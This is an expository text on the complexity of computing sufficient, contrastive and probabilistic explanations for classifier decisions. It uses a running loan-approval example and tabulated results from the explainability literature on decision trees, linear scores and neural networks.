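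A shorter reason comes from the paths that lead to the *opposite* decision. A set of features is sufficient if, for each of these paths, it includes at least one feature whose value for the applicant rules out that path.

| Path to rejection | Features that block it for A | Features that block it for B |
|---|---|---|
| no income | x1 | x1 |
| income, no contract, no clean record | x2 or x3 | x3 |
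| income, no contract, clean record, no savings | x2 or x4 | x4 |

B has only one minimal sufficient reason, {1,3,4}. A has two, {1,2} (income and contract) and {1,3,4} (income, record and savings). A's path ends at the contract and never tests the record or the savings, so a search limited to the features on that path would find {1,2} but miss {1,3,4}.

### The fewest features

A subset-minimal reason can be much longer than a minimum one. Suppose a bank approves anyone with a guarantor, and also anyone who meets 19 other conditions. For an applicant who meets all 20 conditions, the guarantor alone is a sufficient reason. If the deletion procedure starts by removing the guarantor, it returns the other 19 conditions.

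The gap is usually smaller in practice. Marques-Silva tabulates early results in which a solver computed both kinds of reason for small neural networks. The table below gives averages.

| Data set (features) | Subset-minimal: size | Subset-minimal: seconds | Minimum: size | Minimum: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer (9) | 5.15 | 0.20 | 4.86 | 0.41 |
| cleve (13) | 8.62 | 0.32 | 7.89 | 5.14 |
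| voting (16) | 4.56 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 0.25 |
| hepatitis (19) | 11.42 | 0.06 | 9.39 | 2.89 |
| spect (22) | 7.31 | 0.07 | 6.44 | 0.67 |

On average, a minimum reason had at most two fewer features than a subset-minimal one, and on the hepatitis data it took almost 50 times as long to compute. For two other data sets, the results include subset-minimal reasons but no minimum ones.

A minimum sufficient reason is still easy to find for a linear score. Barceló and colleagues fix the most important features first and stop when the worst possible score reaches the threshold. Applicant A's worst score is 3 with only income fixed and 5 with income and contract fixed, so {1,2} is a minimum reason. Exchanging a fixed feature for a less important one cannot raise the worst score, so if the k most important features are not sufficient, no other k features are. The same ranking gives the smallest change,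 because the features that lower the score most when flipped also raise the worst score most when fixed.

For decision trees, the minimum version is NP-complete. It is in NP because we can check any proposed set quickly. To prove it is hard, Barceló and colleagues start from the *dominating set* problem on a network of arrows without cycles. The task is to choose at most k nodes so that every other node has an arrow coming from a chosen one. An example is a network of four nodes in a row, a → b → c → d.

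We build a decision tree that has one feature per node of the graph and tests the nodes from last to first. If a node is 1, the tree moves on to the node before it. If a node is 0, the tree tests only the nodes with arrows into that node, approves if one of them is 1 and rejects otherwise. If all four nodes are 1, the tree approves. The instance to explain is (1,1,1,1), and a sufficient reason for it has to block the four paths that lead to rejection.

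| Path to rejection | Features that block it |
|---|---|
| d = 0, c = 0 | c or d |
| d = 1, c = 0, b = 0 | b or c |
| d = 1, c = 1, b = 0, a = 0 | a or b |
| d = 1, c = 1, b = 1, a = 0 | a |

To block a node's path, we must fix that node or one with an arrow into it, so a set of features that blocks every path is a dominating set. The smallest is {a,c}. The set {a,b,d} also blocks every path, and removing any feature from it would unblock one, so the deletion procedure returns {a,b,d} if it tries removing c first. A program that quickly found minimum reasons for trees could also be used to find the smallest dominating sets quickly.

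Finding a reason is still hard when we look only for short ones. We could try every set of k features, but for five features out of 100 this means about 75 million checks. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, prove that the problem is W[1]-hard when k is the parameter, so under a standard assumption, no algorithm can keep the exponent of its running time constant as k grows. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not overturn this assumption, which is weaker. The problem becomes manageable if the tree has few approving leaves or few rejecting ones. For other trees, a program can use a SAT solver, which decides whether a logical formula is satisfiable. Arenas and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of calls to such a solver is enough to compute a minimum reason for any kind of model with a fast check.

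Ordyniak and colleagues list two versions of the problem for decision trees, and finding a subset-minimal reason is in P while finding a minimum one is NP-hard. Some overviews list decision trees among the models with polynomial-time explanations, which seems to contradict the hardness result. Marques-Silva's map of easy and hard models does this, but it is titled "Computing one XP" (XP is short for explanation), and the procedure behind it returns a *subset-minimal* reason.

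| Task | Linear score | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a set | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Find a subset-minimal set | P | P | one coNP check per feature |
| Decide whether a set of at most k features exists | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The last row follows from the query's two quantifiers, "there is" a set and "for all" completions. In a tree, the fast check handles "for all", which leaves only "there is", as in any NP problem. In a linear score, the ranking handles both. In a network, both remain, because confirming even a correctly guessed set requires solving a coNP-complete problem.

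This shows that the query for networks belongs to Σ₂ᵖ. Proving that it is as hard as any problem in that class requires a reduction, and Barceló and colleagues reduce from a problem that Umans had shown to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The problem is to decide whether at most k conditions *from one particular term* of a formula such as (x1 AND x2) OR x3 guarantee that the formula is true. For the term "x1 AND x2" and k = 1, the answer is no. If we simply turned the formula into a network and ran the query on the instance (1,1,1) with the same k, the answer would be yes, because x3 alone is a sufficient reason.

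To prevent this, Barceló and colleagues join k + 1 copies of the formula with AND and give each copy its own version of every variable outside the term. In the example, this gives

((x1 AND x2) OR x3) AND ((x1 AND x2) OR x3′).

Fixing x3 no longer helps, because x3′ can still be 0. In general, a reason with k features must leave all the extra variables of at least one copy unfixed. In that copy, the features fixed from the term must guarantee the output on their own, as Umans's problem requires.

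### How sufficient and contrastive reasons determine each other

A contrastive reason is a set of features that can change the output if their values change. Applicant A's subset-minimal contrastive reasons are {1}, {2,3} and {2,4}. These are also the three sets of features that block the paths to rejection in the loan tree.

For any model, sufficient and contrastive reasons are linked through *hitting sets*. A hitting set of a family of sets shares at least one element with each set in the family. It is minimal if removing any of its elements would leave a set that is no longer a hitting set. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the subset-minimal sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the subset-minimal contrastive reasons, and vice versa.

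The link rests on one observation. A set Y is contrastive if and only if the features outside Y are *not* a sufficient reason, because both statements mean that some completion of those features has a different output. The rest of the proof takes a few steps:

1. Suppose that a set X misses some contrastive reason Y. Then we can keep X fixed and change the output by altering Y, so X is not sufficient.
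2. Suppose that X is not sufficient. Then some instance agrees with the original on X and has a different output. The features on which the two instances differ form a contrastive reason, and X misses it.
3. X is therefore sufficient exactly when it hits every contrastive reason. It is enough to hit the subset-minimal ones, since every other contrastive reason contains one of them. The smallest sets that do this, in the sense that they cannot lose a feature, are the subset-minimal sufficient reasons.
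4. The converse works in the same way. If Y misses a sufficient reason, altering Y leaves that reason in place and the output cannot change. If Y is not contrastive, the features outside Y are a sufficient reason that Y misses.

Applicant A's subset-minimal sufficient reasons are {1,2} and {1,3,4}, and the contrastive reasons are the minimal sets that hit both. Feature 1 is in both, so {1} is a contrastive reason. Without feature 1, we need feature 2 to hit the first set and either 3 or 4 to hit the second, which gives {2,3} and {2,4}. The same method recovers the sufficient reasons from the contrastive ones. To hit {1}, {2,3} and {2,4}, we need feature 1 and either 2 or both 3 and 4, which gives {1,2} and {1,3,4}. Applicant B's only subset-minimal sufficient reason is {1,3,4}, so each of those three features is a contrastive reason by itself.

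Ignatiev and colleagues derive the theorem from Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosis. They treat the applicant's feature values and the statement "the decision is different" as constraints that cannot all hold. The minimal sets of values that cause the contradiction are sufficient reasons, and the minimal sets whose removal resolves it are contrastive reasons. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) gives a direct proof for a more general setting, in which the input may have missing values.

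It also follows that a feature appears in some subset-minimal sufficient reason if and only if it appears in some subset-minimal contrastive one (*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, 2022). The duality can also provide short proofs that a sufficient reason is minimum. A's contrastive reasons {1} and {2,3} have no feature in common, so every sufficient reason for A needs at least two features. The sufficient reason {1,2} has exactly two, so it is minimum.

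### Listing all the reasons

The duality also gives an algorithm for listing every subset-minimal reason of both kinds. Each round, it picks a smallest set that hits all the contrastive reasons found so far and contains no sufficient reason found so far. If this set is sufficient, it is a new sufficient reason. If not, the features outside it form a contrastive reason, which the deletion procedure shrinks to a subset-minimal one. The algorithm stops when no set meets both conditions. The table shows one possible run for applicant A.

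| Round | Proposed set | Is it sufficient? | New reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | { } | no, (0,0,0,0) scores 0 | contrastive: {1} |
| 2 | {1} | no, (1,0,0,0) scores 3 | contrastive: {2,3} |
| 3 | {1,2} | yes | sufficient: {1,2} |
| 4 | {1,3} | no, (1,0,1,0) scores 4 | contrastive: {2,4} |
| 5 | {1,3,4} | yes | sufficient: {1,3,4} |
| 6 | no set left | | |

Each round of the algorithm before the last finds a new contrastive reason. The first sufficient reason it finds is also a minimum one, because every sufficient reason must share a feature with each contrastive reason found so far, and the proposed set is the smallest that does. Finding that set is NP-hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern optimisation solvers can do it in practice, and that this is often faster than searching for a minimum reason directly.

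Ignatiev and colleagues describe their hitting-set method as the first algorithm for enumerating abductive explanations. Shih, Choi and Darwiche could already list them in 2018, but only by using a decision diagram. The hitting-set method needs only a way to check whether a set of features is enough to settle the decision.

The list of sufficient reasons can still be too long to compute or read. Audemard and colleagues prove that a decision tree can give an instance exponentially many sufficient reasons, even if we count only the minimum ones. Consider a tree that tests 20 pairs of features in order. If the first feature of a pair is present, the tree moves on to the next pair. If it is missing, the tree tests the second feature, then approves the applicant if it is present and rejects them if not. An applicant who has the first feature of every pair is also approved. For an applicant with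 all 40 features, each minimum sufficient reason consists of one feature from each pair, so a tree with only 40 test nodes gives 2²⁰ of them, more than a million.

The same applicant has only 20 subset-minimal contrastive reasons, one for each pair. Audemard and colleagues prove that an algorithm can list all the contrastive reasons for a tree in polynomial time. Each reason comes from a leaf with the opposite decision and consists of the features on which the instance differs from the path to that leaf, so there are at most as many reasons as such leaves.

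Audemard and colleagues also counted the sufficient reasons for the decisions of a tree trained on images of handwritten digits. One image had 482,185,073,664 of them, and the two they display differ in many pixels. A single reason therefore gives little information about the others, so Audemard and colleagues suggest summarising the set by the features that appear in every reason or in at least one.

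In models other than trees, contrastive reasons can be just as numerous. Suppose a bank gives one point for each of 20 features and approves anyone with at least 11 points. For an applicant with all 20, any 11 features are a minimum sufficient reason and any 10 are a minimum contrastive reason, so there are 167,960 of the first kind and 184,756 of the second. Finding one of either kind still only requires counting.

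## When does no explanation exist, and which inputs count as possible?

One image of a digit had hundreds of billions of sufficient reasons, but a query can also have no answer. A query for a sufficient reason of any length always has an answer, because the whole instance is one. This is partly why Barceló and colleagues included a size limit k in their query, since a sufficient reason is more informative when it fixes fewer features.

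A counterfactual exists exactly when the model gives each output for at least one allowed input. If the model is constant, giving the same output for every allowed input, Barceló and colleagues set the minimum change to ∞. In a decision tree that never tests a feature twice on one path, each leaf has an input that reaches it, so we only need to check that both outputs appear among the leaves. For a linear score, we compute the highest and lowest possible totals, which are 7 and 0 for the loan rule, and check whether the threshold separates them. For a neural network, deciding whether a counterfactual exists is NP-complete, because it amounts to deciding whether a logical formula is satisfiable.

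Recognising a constant model is hard, which also prevents fast algorithms from guaranteeing short sufficient reasons. *Certification with an NP Oracle* (2022) uses the older term *certificate* for a sufficient reason. It defines a model's certificate complexity as the size of the smallest certificate for an input, maximised over all inputs. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can keep its certificates below any fixed function of the certificate complexity, however fast the function grows.

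This is because a constant model has certificate complexity 0, so the guarantee would be some fixed number, say ten features. We can take a logical formula that is false for some assignment, make eleven copies with separate variables, and join them with OR. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the joined model is constant and the algorithm returns at most ten features. If it is satisfiable, a sufficient reason for the output 0 must contain at least eleven features, one from each copy, because a copy with no fixed variables could become true. We could therefore tell from the length of the answer whether the formula is satisfiable.

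Some models have no short sufficient reasons. A *parity* model outputs 1 if the number of ones in the input is odd. Changing any single feature changes the output, so the only sufficient reason for any instance is the whole instance. With 784 pixels, the answer to the minimum sufficient reason query is "no" for every k up to 783. The model can still be small, since a decision diagram needs at most two nodes per feature to track whether the count so far is odd or even.

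### Features that cannot change

Applicant C needs only an income to be approved. If C can't get one, the best remaining option is a permanent contract, which gives (0,1,1,1) and a score of 4. That score is too low for approval, so C has no counterfactual.

If some features are frozen, a counterfactual exists exactly when the frozen features are *not* a sufficient reason for the decision. C's missing income is a sufficient reason, so changing C's other features can't help. Checking whether an applicant can do anything therefore means checking a sufficient reason, which is computationally hard for neural networks. A bank that uses a neural network needs a proof before telling an applicant "nothing you could change would help", because a failed search may have missed a counterfactual.

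### Inputs that cannot occur

So far, all 16 combinations of the four loan features have counted as possible. Suppose we know that everyone with a permanent contract has an income, so x2 implies x1. This excludes the four combinations with a contract and no income. We then apply the definitions of sufficient and contrastive reasons only to the remaining twelve.

| Applicant A | All 16 inputs | The 12 possible inputs |
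|---|---|---|
| Subset-minimal sufficient reasons | {1,2}, {1,3,4} | {2}, {1,3,4} |
| Subset-minimal contrastive reasons | {1}, {2,3}, {2,4} | {1,2}, {2,3}, {2,4} |
| Size of the minimum change | 1 | 2 |

The contract alone is now enough for approval, because every possible input with the contract also has the income, and the two together are worth five points. But A can no longer lose only the income, since (0,1,1,1) is impossible, so every change that leads to a rejection alters at least two features. The sets in each column are still the minimal hitting sets of those in the other column. The rule still approves five inputs, now out of twelve possible ones.

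Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) prove in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* how excluding impossible inputs changes the two kinds of reason. Every old sufficient reason remains sufficient, and may need fewer features, because it has to guarantee the decision over fewer inputs. Every new contrastive reason contains an old one, because fewer inputs are available to show that the decision can change. Parity shows how large the effect can be. If a model computes the parity of three features a, b and c, the only sufficient reason for its decision on (1,1,1) is all three features. If a and b are equal in every possible input, they cancel out, and c alone is sufficient.

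Constraints can also create reasons that look perverse. Yu and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 if at least two of a, b and c are 1. Without constraints, the reason for its output on (1,1,0) is that a and b are 1. If a and b are always both 1 when c is 0, then "c is 0" is also a sufficient reason for the output 1, even though changing an input to 0 can never change this model's output from 0 to 1.

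Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, show that a program explaining an approval under constraints should count impossible inputs as approved, by replacing the rule with "if the constraint holds, then the rule approves". Counting them as rejected, which may seem more natural, gives the longest reasons. For A, it would give {1,2} again. In one of their examples, a company interviews a student who took probability and artificial intelligence but not logic. Without constraints, all three facts are needed to settle the decision. Once we add that probability is a prerequisite for artificial intelligence, we can drop the fact that the student took probability.

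Yu and colleagues automatically extracted such constraints in the form of if-then rules with no exceptions in the training data. They then measured the average size of the smallest reasons for three kinds of model. The table shows their results for census data, where the models predict whether a person earns at least $50,000, and for lending data.

| Data and model | Sufficient: before | Sufficient: after | Contrastive: before | Contrastive: after |
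|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, decision list | 7.46 | 3.65 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Census, boosted trees | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| Census, binarised network | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |
| Lending, decision list | 5.30 | 4.30 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Lending, boosted trees | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| Lending, binarised network | 4.36 | 2.49 | 1.35 | 1.90 |

In extreme cases, a smallest sufficient reason shrank from 17 features to 2, and a smallest contrastive reason grew from 1 to 15. Many of the one-feature changes in the "before" column therefore led to inputs that the rules exclude. The rules were about 99% accurate on test data, and the guarantee doesn't cover the few real people who will break them. Yu and colleagues suggest listing the rules that each explanation relies on. A program can find these by dropping one rule at a time and checking whether the reason still holds. For the reason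 {2}, the list would contain "a permanent contract implies an income", which A could dispute.

Shorter reasons can also be misleading. Suppose a bank's model approves exactly the applicants who have an income. Given the same constraint, "you have a permanent contract" is a subset-minimal sufficient reason for A's approval, although the model never uses the contract. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, call such reasons superfluous and show that there can be exponentially many. For example, if a model uses only feature 11, and feature 11 is 1 exactly when at least five of the other ten are, then an instance of eleven ones has 252 superfluous reasons of five features each, in addition to the reason consisting of feature 11 alone.

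Their remedy compares the *coverage* of reasons, meaning the possible instances each one applies to. It discards a reason if another covers all the same instances and more. In the income-only bank, "income" covers eight possible instances and "contract" covers only four of these, so the remedy keeps only "income". Under the original loan rule, it keeps both {2} and {1,3,4}, because B satisfies only the second. This comparison takes considerably more computation. Cooper and Amgoud can reduce it by checking only a sample of instances, such as a data set, but the explanations may then contradict each other. In the sample, one feature may be enough to explain every approval and another every rejection, but a new applicant may have both.

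### Leaving realism to a second model

Nobody can write down rules for which images are realistic. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, therefore assume a second classifier, the *context indicator* π, which outputs 1 for realistic inputs and 0 for all others. They give the example of a small decision tree that tells images of 0 from images of 1. A set of pixels may fail to be a sufficient reason only because some way of filling in the rest, perhaps with part of a cat, changes the answer. The indicator enters the queries as follows:

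- S is a sufficient reason if, for every completion z of S, π(z) = 1 implies M(z) = M(x).
- The minimum change is the distance to the nearest y with π(y) = 1 and M(y) ≠ M(x).
- Counting includes only completions with π(z) = 1.

If π accepts every input, these are the original queries. If π is a neural network, the answers become much harder to compute, even when the model being explained is simple.

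| Query | Decision diagram alone | Linear score alone | Either one, with a network as π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Restricting which inputs count as realistic can make even a simple model hard to explain, as the vertex cover problem shows. Let the model be a small tree that approves only (0,0,0,0), which represents the empty set of nodes, and let the indicator π accept only the empty set and sets that cover the graph. Every input other than (0,0,0,0) changes the decision, so the smallest realistic change from (0,0,0,0) is the smallest cover. The difficulty comes from π, and a linear score could replace the tree. Amir and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, explaining a model over the inputs an indicator accepts is at least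 as hard as explaining the indicator itself.

Minimum change is NP-complete even when the model and the indicator π are both linear. Suppose that four features are worth 3, 5, 6 and 9 points, and the instance has none of them. The model approves totals of at least 14, and π accepts totals of at most 14, so the features of a realistic counterfactual must add up to exactly 14, as 5 and 9 do. Deciding whether some set of features reaches an exact total is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete even without a limit on how many features change. It is therefore hard to decide whether any realistic counterfactual exists.

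Decision trees avoid this because we can attach a copy of the model's tree to each accepting leaf of the indicator's tree, which gives one tree of manageable size. Amir and colleagues state the same result for free binary decision diagrams, but this is doubtful because deciding whether any input satisfies two such diagrams is NP-complete when they test the features in different orders.

In practice, π is itself a trained model that only approximates which inputs are realistic, so an explanation can be exactly correct relative to π and still depend on an unrealistic input that π wrongly accepts. Artelt and colleagues found no complexity results for other notions of plausibility, or for *causal* counterfactuals, in which changing one feature changes others.

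### Staying close to the instance

Another common restriction allows only inputs near the instance. Each numerical feature may change by at most ε, and the resulting region is called a ball of radius ε. Neural network verifiers usually work on such regions. A set of features is sufficient within the ball if, with those features fixed, changing the others by up to ε each cannot change the output.

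With yes/no features, the radius can be the number of features that change. For applicant A, with all 16 inputs possible again, the smallest sufficient reason depends on the radius:

| Radius | Smallest sufficient reason | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the empty set | the ball contains only A |
| 1 | {1} | losing the income is the only single change that leads to a rejection |
| 2 or more | {1,2} | losing the contract and either the record or the savings also does |

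At radius 1, "you have an income" is a correct reason, even though the bank rejects an applicant who has only an income and savings. That applicant differs from A in two features, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Similarly, if pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, fixing a sufficient set of pixels guarantees the class only under faint changes to the rest of the image. Turning a black background white could still change the class. If ε is smaller than the distance to the nearest counterfactual, the empty set is sufficient because no change within ε alters the class, though larger changes to the pixels still can.

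The length of a reason can therefore depend as much on the choice of ε as on the model, so two explanations are comparable only if they use the same radius. A ball also doesn't match the set of realistic inputs, because it contains the instance with random noise added and excludes most other real images of the same digit.

### What a counterfactual explainer can promise

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) study which properties a method for producing counterfactuals can guarantee for every classifier and every instance. They assume the classifier is not constant and state nine axioms.

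| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every query receives at least one explanation |
| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Instances of the same class receive the same explanations |
| Feasibility | An explanation contains only values that the instance has |
| Coreness | It contains only values that every instance of the class has |
| Sceptical validity | Replacing all the values in it, in any way, changes the class |
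| Novelty | It contains only values that the instance lacks |
| Strong validity | Every instance with these values has a different class |
| Weak validity | Putting these values into the instance changes its class |

Seven combinations of axioms are provably impossible, and all of them include Success. An explainer that never returned anything would trivially satisfy the other eight axioms, so the conflicts arise only because Success requires the explainer to return something. A single counterexample rules out a combination, and the loan rule provides several.

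| Impossible together with Success | A case where no explanation qualifies |
|---|---|
| Non-triviality, Coreness | Rejected loan applicants have no value in common |
| Non-triviality, Equivalence, Feasibility | The same applicants would need a shared explanation made of their own values |
| Non-triviality, Equivalence, Novelty | Every value occurs in some rejected application, so none is new to all of them |
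| Non-triviality, Feasibility, Novelty | A value cannot be both present and absent |
| Feasibility, Weak validity | Putting an applicant's own values back changes nothing |
| Novelty, Strong validity | In two-feature parity, the opposite of (1,1) is (0,0), which has the same output |
| Feasibility, Sceptical validity | A classifier with three-valued features, described below |

For the last row, Amgoud and Cooper describe a classifier that chooses an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. When the day is freezing and the friend prefers reading, it chooses the cinema. It would still choose the cinema if only the activity changed to climbing, if only the temperature changed to mild, or if the day were mild and the friend preferred skiing. So there is no set of values for which replacing all of them guarantees a different choice.

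The axioms lead to five families of explainers. Amgoud and Cooper call them necessary and sufficient reasons, but "sufficient" here means sufficient for a *different* decision. The last column gives the subset-minimal answers for applicant C.

| Family | What it returns | Can it return "none"? | For applicant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | values without which no instance has this class | yes | none |
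| Local necessary | the instance's own values, if replacing them all is certain to change the class | yes, if features have more than two values | no income |
| Global sufficient | values that guarantee a different class in any instance | no | income and contract; or income, record and savings |
| Sceptical sufficient | the same, using only values the instance lacks | yes | income and contract |
| Credulous sufficient | new values that change the class of this instance | no | income |

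Nearly all existing counterfactual explainers, including those that look for the closest counterfactual, are credulous. They can always return an explanation, but Amgoud and Cooper point out that this may not hold if some features can't change, as with C's income. They can also fail to return one if the change must stay below a set distance. For example, an applicant with only a clean record needs two changes, so an explainer that permits just one returns nothing.

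They also compare how hard it is to check an explanation with how hard it is to find one, for yes/no features and a classifier given as a logical formula. We can check a credulous explanation by running the classifier once on the altered instance, but finding one is NP-hard, even if we assume the classifier is not constant. If a fast program found a counterfactual whenever one existed, we could decide whether any formula is satisfiable by running the program on it and checking the answer.

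Sceptical sufficient reasons are easy to find, although checking one is coNP-complete. To find one, we flip every feature and run the classifier. If the class changes, the fully flipped instance is such a reason. If it doesn't, none exists, because any smaller set of new values is also part of that instance. Flipping all of C's features gives (1,1,0,0), which scores 5, so a reason exists. This reason includes losing the clean record and the savings, which would be bad advice for C. Shortening it to "income and contract" requires the coNP-complete check.

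Finding an explanation with the fewest changes or the shortest distance is NP-hard. Confirming that a proposed explanation is optimal is coNP-complete because we have to rule out every closer one.

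## What if the guarantee only has to hold most of the time?

A sufficient reason allows no exceptions, even among billions of completions. Counting completions shows how common exceptions are. If the bank knows only that applicant A has an income, it approves five of the eight completions. If it also knows about the clean payment record, it approves three of four, and the exception is an applicant with neither a contract nor savings. Neither set of features is a sufficient reason, but the second comes closer.

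### Counting completions

In a decision tree, every completion ends at exactly one leaf, so we can add up the shares that reach the approving leaves. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* computes the probability of a prediction in this way, path by path. With A's income fixed, half of the completions have a permanent contract and are approved. Another eighth lack the contract but have both a clean record and savings, so 5/8 of the completions are approved in total. The computation time grows only polynomially with the size of the tree.

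For a linear score, counting is #P-complete, although the smallest change and the smallest sufficient reason are both easy to find. Those two queries depend only on the highest or lowest reachable score, whereas a count depends on how all the scores are distributed. Barceló and colleagues prove that counting is #P-complete by a reduction from counting the selections of items that fit into a knapsack.

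If the weights are small whole numbers, we can still count quickly by recording how many completions reach each score. We start with A's income, which gives 3 points, and add the open features one by one.

| Features included | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Score 6 | Score 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| income | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| and contract | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| and record | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
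| and savings | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Each row is the previous row plus a copy of it shifted by the new feature's weight. The last row has 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 completions with at least 5 points. The table needs a column for every possible score, so this method becomes impractical if the weights have 20 digits.

Barceló and colleagues show that a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the count for any linear score to within a chosen percentage. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for neural networks, even with randomness, because it would have to distinguish a count of zero from any other count, which amounts to deciding satisfiability.

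Random sampling works for every model but controls only the absolute error. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,500 random completions are enough to estimate the share of exceptions to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, regardless of the number of features. But a sample of that size will probably contain no exceptions whether their true share is zero or one in a billion.

### Reasons that hold with probability δ

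A set S of features is a *δ-sufficient reason* for an instance x if

Pr[M(z) = M(x) | z agrees with x on S] ≥ δ,

where z is a random completion in which each open feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If δ = 1, this is an ordinary sufficient reason. For applicant A, income alone is a 5/8-sufficient reason, and income with a clean record is a 3/4-sufficient one.

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, argue for this weaker requirement because exact reasons can be very large. A small, specially designed patch pasted over one region of an image can often change the classifier's answer. An exact reason has to rule out every such patch, so it must cover much of the image even if the object is small. They also point out that practical methods such as Anchors already use sampling to estimate how often the guarantee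 holds.

Even for a linear score, an exact reason can be far larger than a probabilistic one. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a model with 1,000 features, where the first is worth 1,000 points, each of the others is worth one, and the threshold is 1,250. For an instance that has every feature, an exact reason needs the first feature and 250 others. Fixing only the first feature gives the same decision with a probability above 0.999999, because a random completion has about 500 of the other features and almost never fewer than 250.

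These probabilities depend on how we fill in the open features. If each one is present with probability 0.9 instead of one half, A's income alone preserves the approval with probability 0.98, but if each is present with probability 0.1, it does so with probability only 0.11. Subercaseaux and colleagues illustrate a 0.95-sufficient reason with a rejected bank customer and say that 95% of applicants with the same profile would also be rejected, which is true only if real applicants resemble random completions.

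### When another fact weakens the reason

For applicant B, who has no permanent contract, the share can fall when we fix another feature.

| Features of B that we fix | Share of completions approved |
|---|---|
| none | 5/16 |
| income | 5/8 |
| income, no contract | 1/4 |
| income, no contract, record | 1/2 |
| income, record | 3/4 |
| income, record, savings | 1 |

Adding "no contract" to "income" lowers the share from 5/8 to 1/4, because B's lack of a contract counts against approval. Sufficiency with probability δ is therefore not monotone, so the deletion procedure can miss a smaller set.

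Suppose δ is 0.6 and the procedure tries to drop B's record, savings, contract and income, in that order. It keeps the record and the savings, because dropping either from the full instance lowers the share to 1/2. It then drops "no contract" and keeps the income, because the record and savings alone give only 1/2. The result is {1,3,4}, although {1} would have been enough. In a second pass, with "no contract" gone, the procedure can drop the record and then the savings, which leaves {1}.

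More passes do not always help. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives a tree with three features that outputs 1 unless exactly two of them are present. Let the instance be (1,1,1) and δ be 5/8. Dropping any one feature lowers the share to 1/2, so the procedure stops immediately and keeps all three. But the empty set is already a 5/8-sufficient reason, because the tree outputs 1 for five of the eight inputs. The procedure would have to drop all three features at once to find it.

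Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a subset-minimal δ-sufficient reason for every decision tree, instance and δ. When δ = 1, the deletion procedure finds one in polynomial time.

The proof starts with a logical formula in which some variables have fixed values and the others are random. The question is whether we can make some of the fixed variables random too without lowering the expected number of true clauses. Fixing a variable can make some clauses more likely to be true and others less likely, so the effect of releasing it depends on which others we release. Arenas and colleagues show that this question is NP-hard even if each clause has only two literals. They then build a decision tree for which the fraction of completions with output 1 equals the expected fraction of true clauses.

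They also identify two kinds of tree that avoid the problem:

- In a *monotone* model, changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. If a δ-sufficient reason for an output of 1 is not subset-minimal, we can always drop some single feature from it, so repeated deletion works as long as counting is fast. The loan tree is monotone, which is why the second pass succeeded for B.
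- In a tree with a small *split number*, the part below any node shares few features with the rest of the tree. An algorithm can then work upwards from the leaves and find even a minimum reason in polynomial time. The loan tree tests each feature only once, so its split number is 0.

### Harder than the exact query

Finding a minimum δ-sufficient reason is hard for decision trees at every fixed δ, including δ = 1. For neural networks, allowing exceptions makes the query harder in theory. Wäldchen and colleagues study Boolean circuits, which ReLU networks can simulate, and prove that deciding whether a δ-sufficient reason with at most k features exists is complete for the class NP^PP. PP includes problems such as deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula, and NP^PP covers problems that an NP search can solve when it has access to answers to such problems. Here the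 search is for a set of features, and checking a set requires counting, whereas checking an exact reason only requires looking for a single counterexample.

Part of this difficulty comes from borderline cases, where the true share is too close to δ for sampling to determine which side it is on. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore consider a version of the problem in which a set's share is either at least δ or at most δ − γ, for some gap γ. Sampling can then check any proposed set, and only the search for the set remains hard.

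The search is hard enough to rule out useful approximations. Even with the gap, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest unless P = NP, where d is the number of features and α is any positive constant below 1. For 1,000 features and α = 0.1, this factor is about 500. Returning the whole instance achieves a factor of 1,000 whenever the smallest reason has at least one feature, so no fast algorithm can guarantee a much better result than this trivial answer.

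Subercaseaux and colleagues cite a similar limit for decision trees, which Kozachinskiy proved in 2023. The proof assumes that no algorithm solves satisfiability in *quasi-polynomial* time, meaning that the exponent in the running time grows no faster than a power of log n. OpenAI's algorithm of October 2026 is much slower than that, so the assumption still stands.

### What fast algorithms can guarantee

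For a linear score, ranking the features by importance works here too. B's income has an importance of 3, the record and the savings have 1 each, and the missing contract has −2 because it hurts the application. Fixing the features in this order gives shares of 5/8, 3/4, 1 and 1. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that no set of k features has a higher share than the k most important ones. An algorithm therefore needs to consider only one set of each size, and it can find the right size by repeatedly halving the range of sizes.

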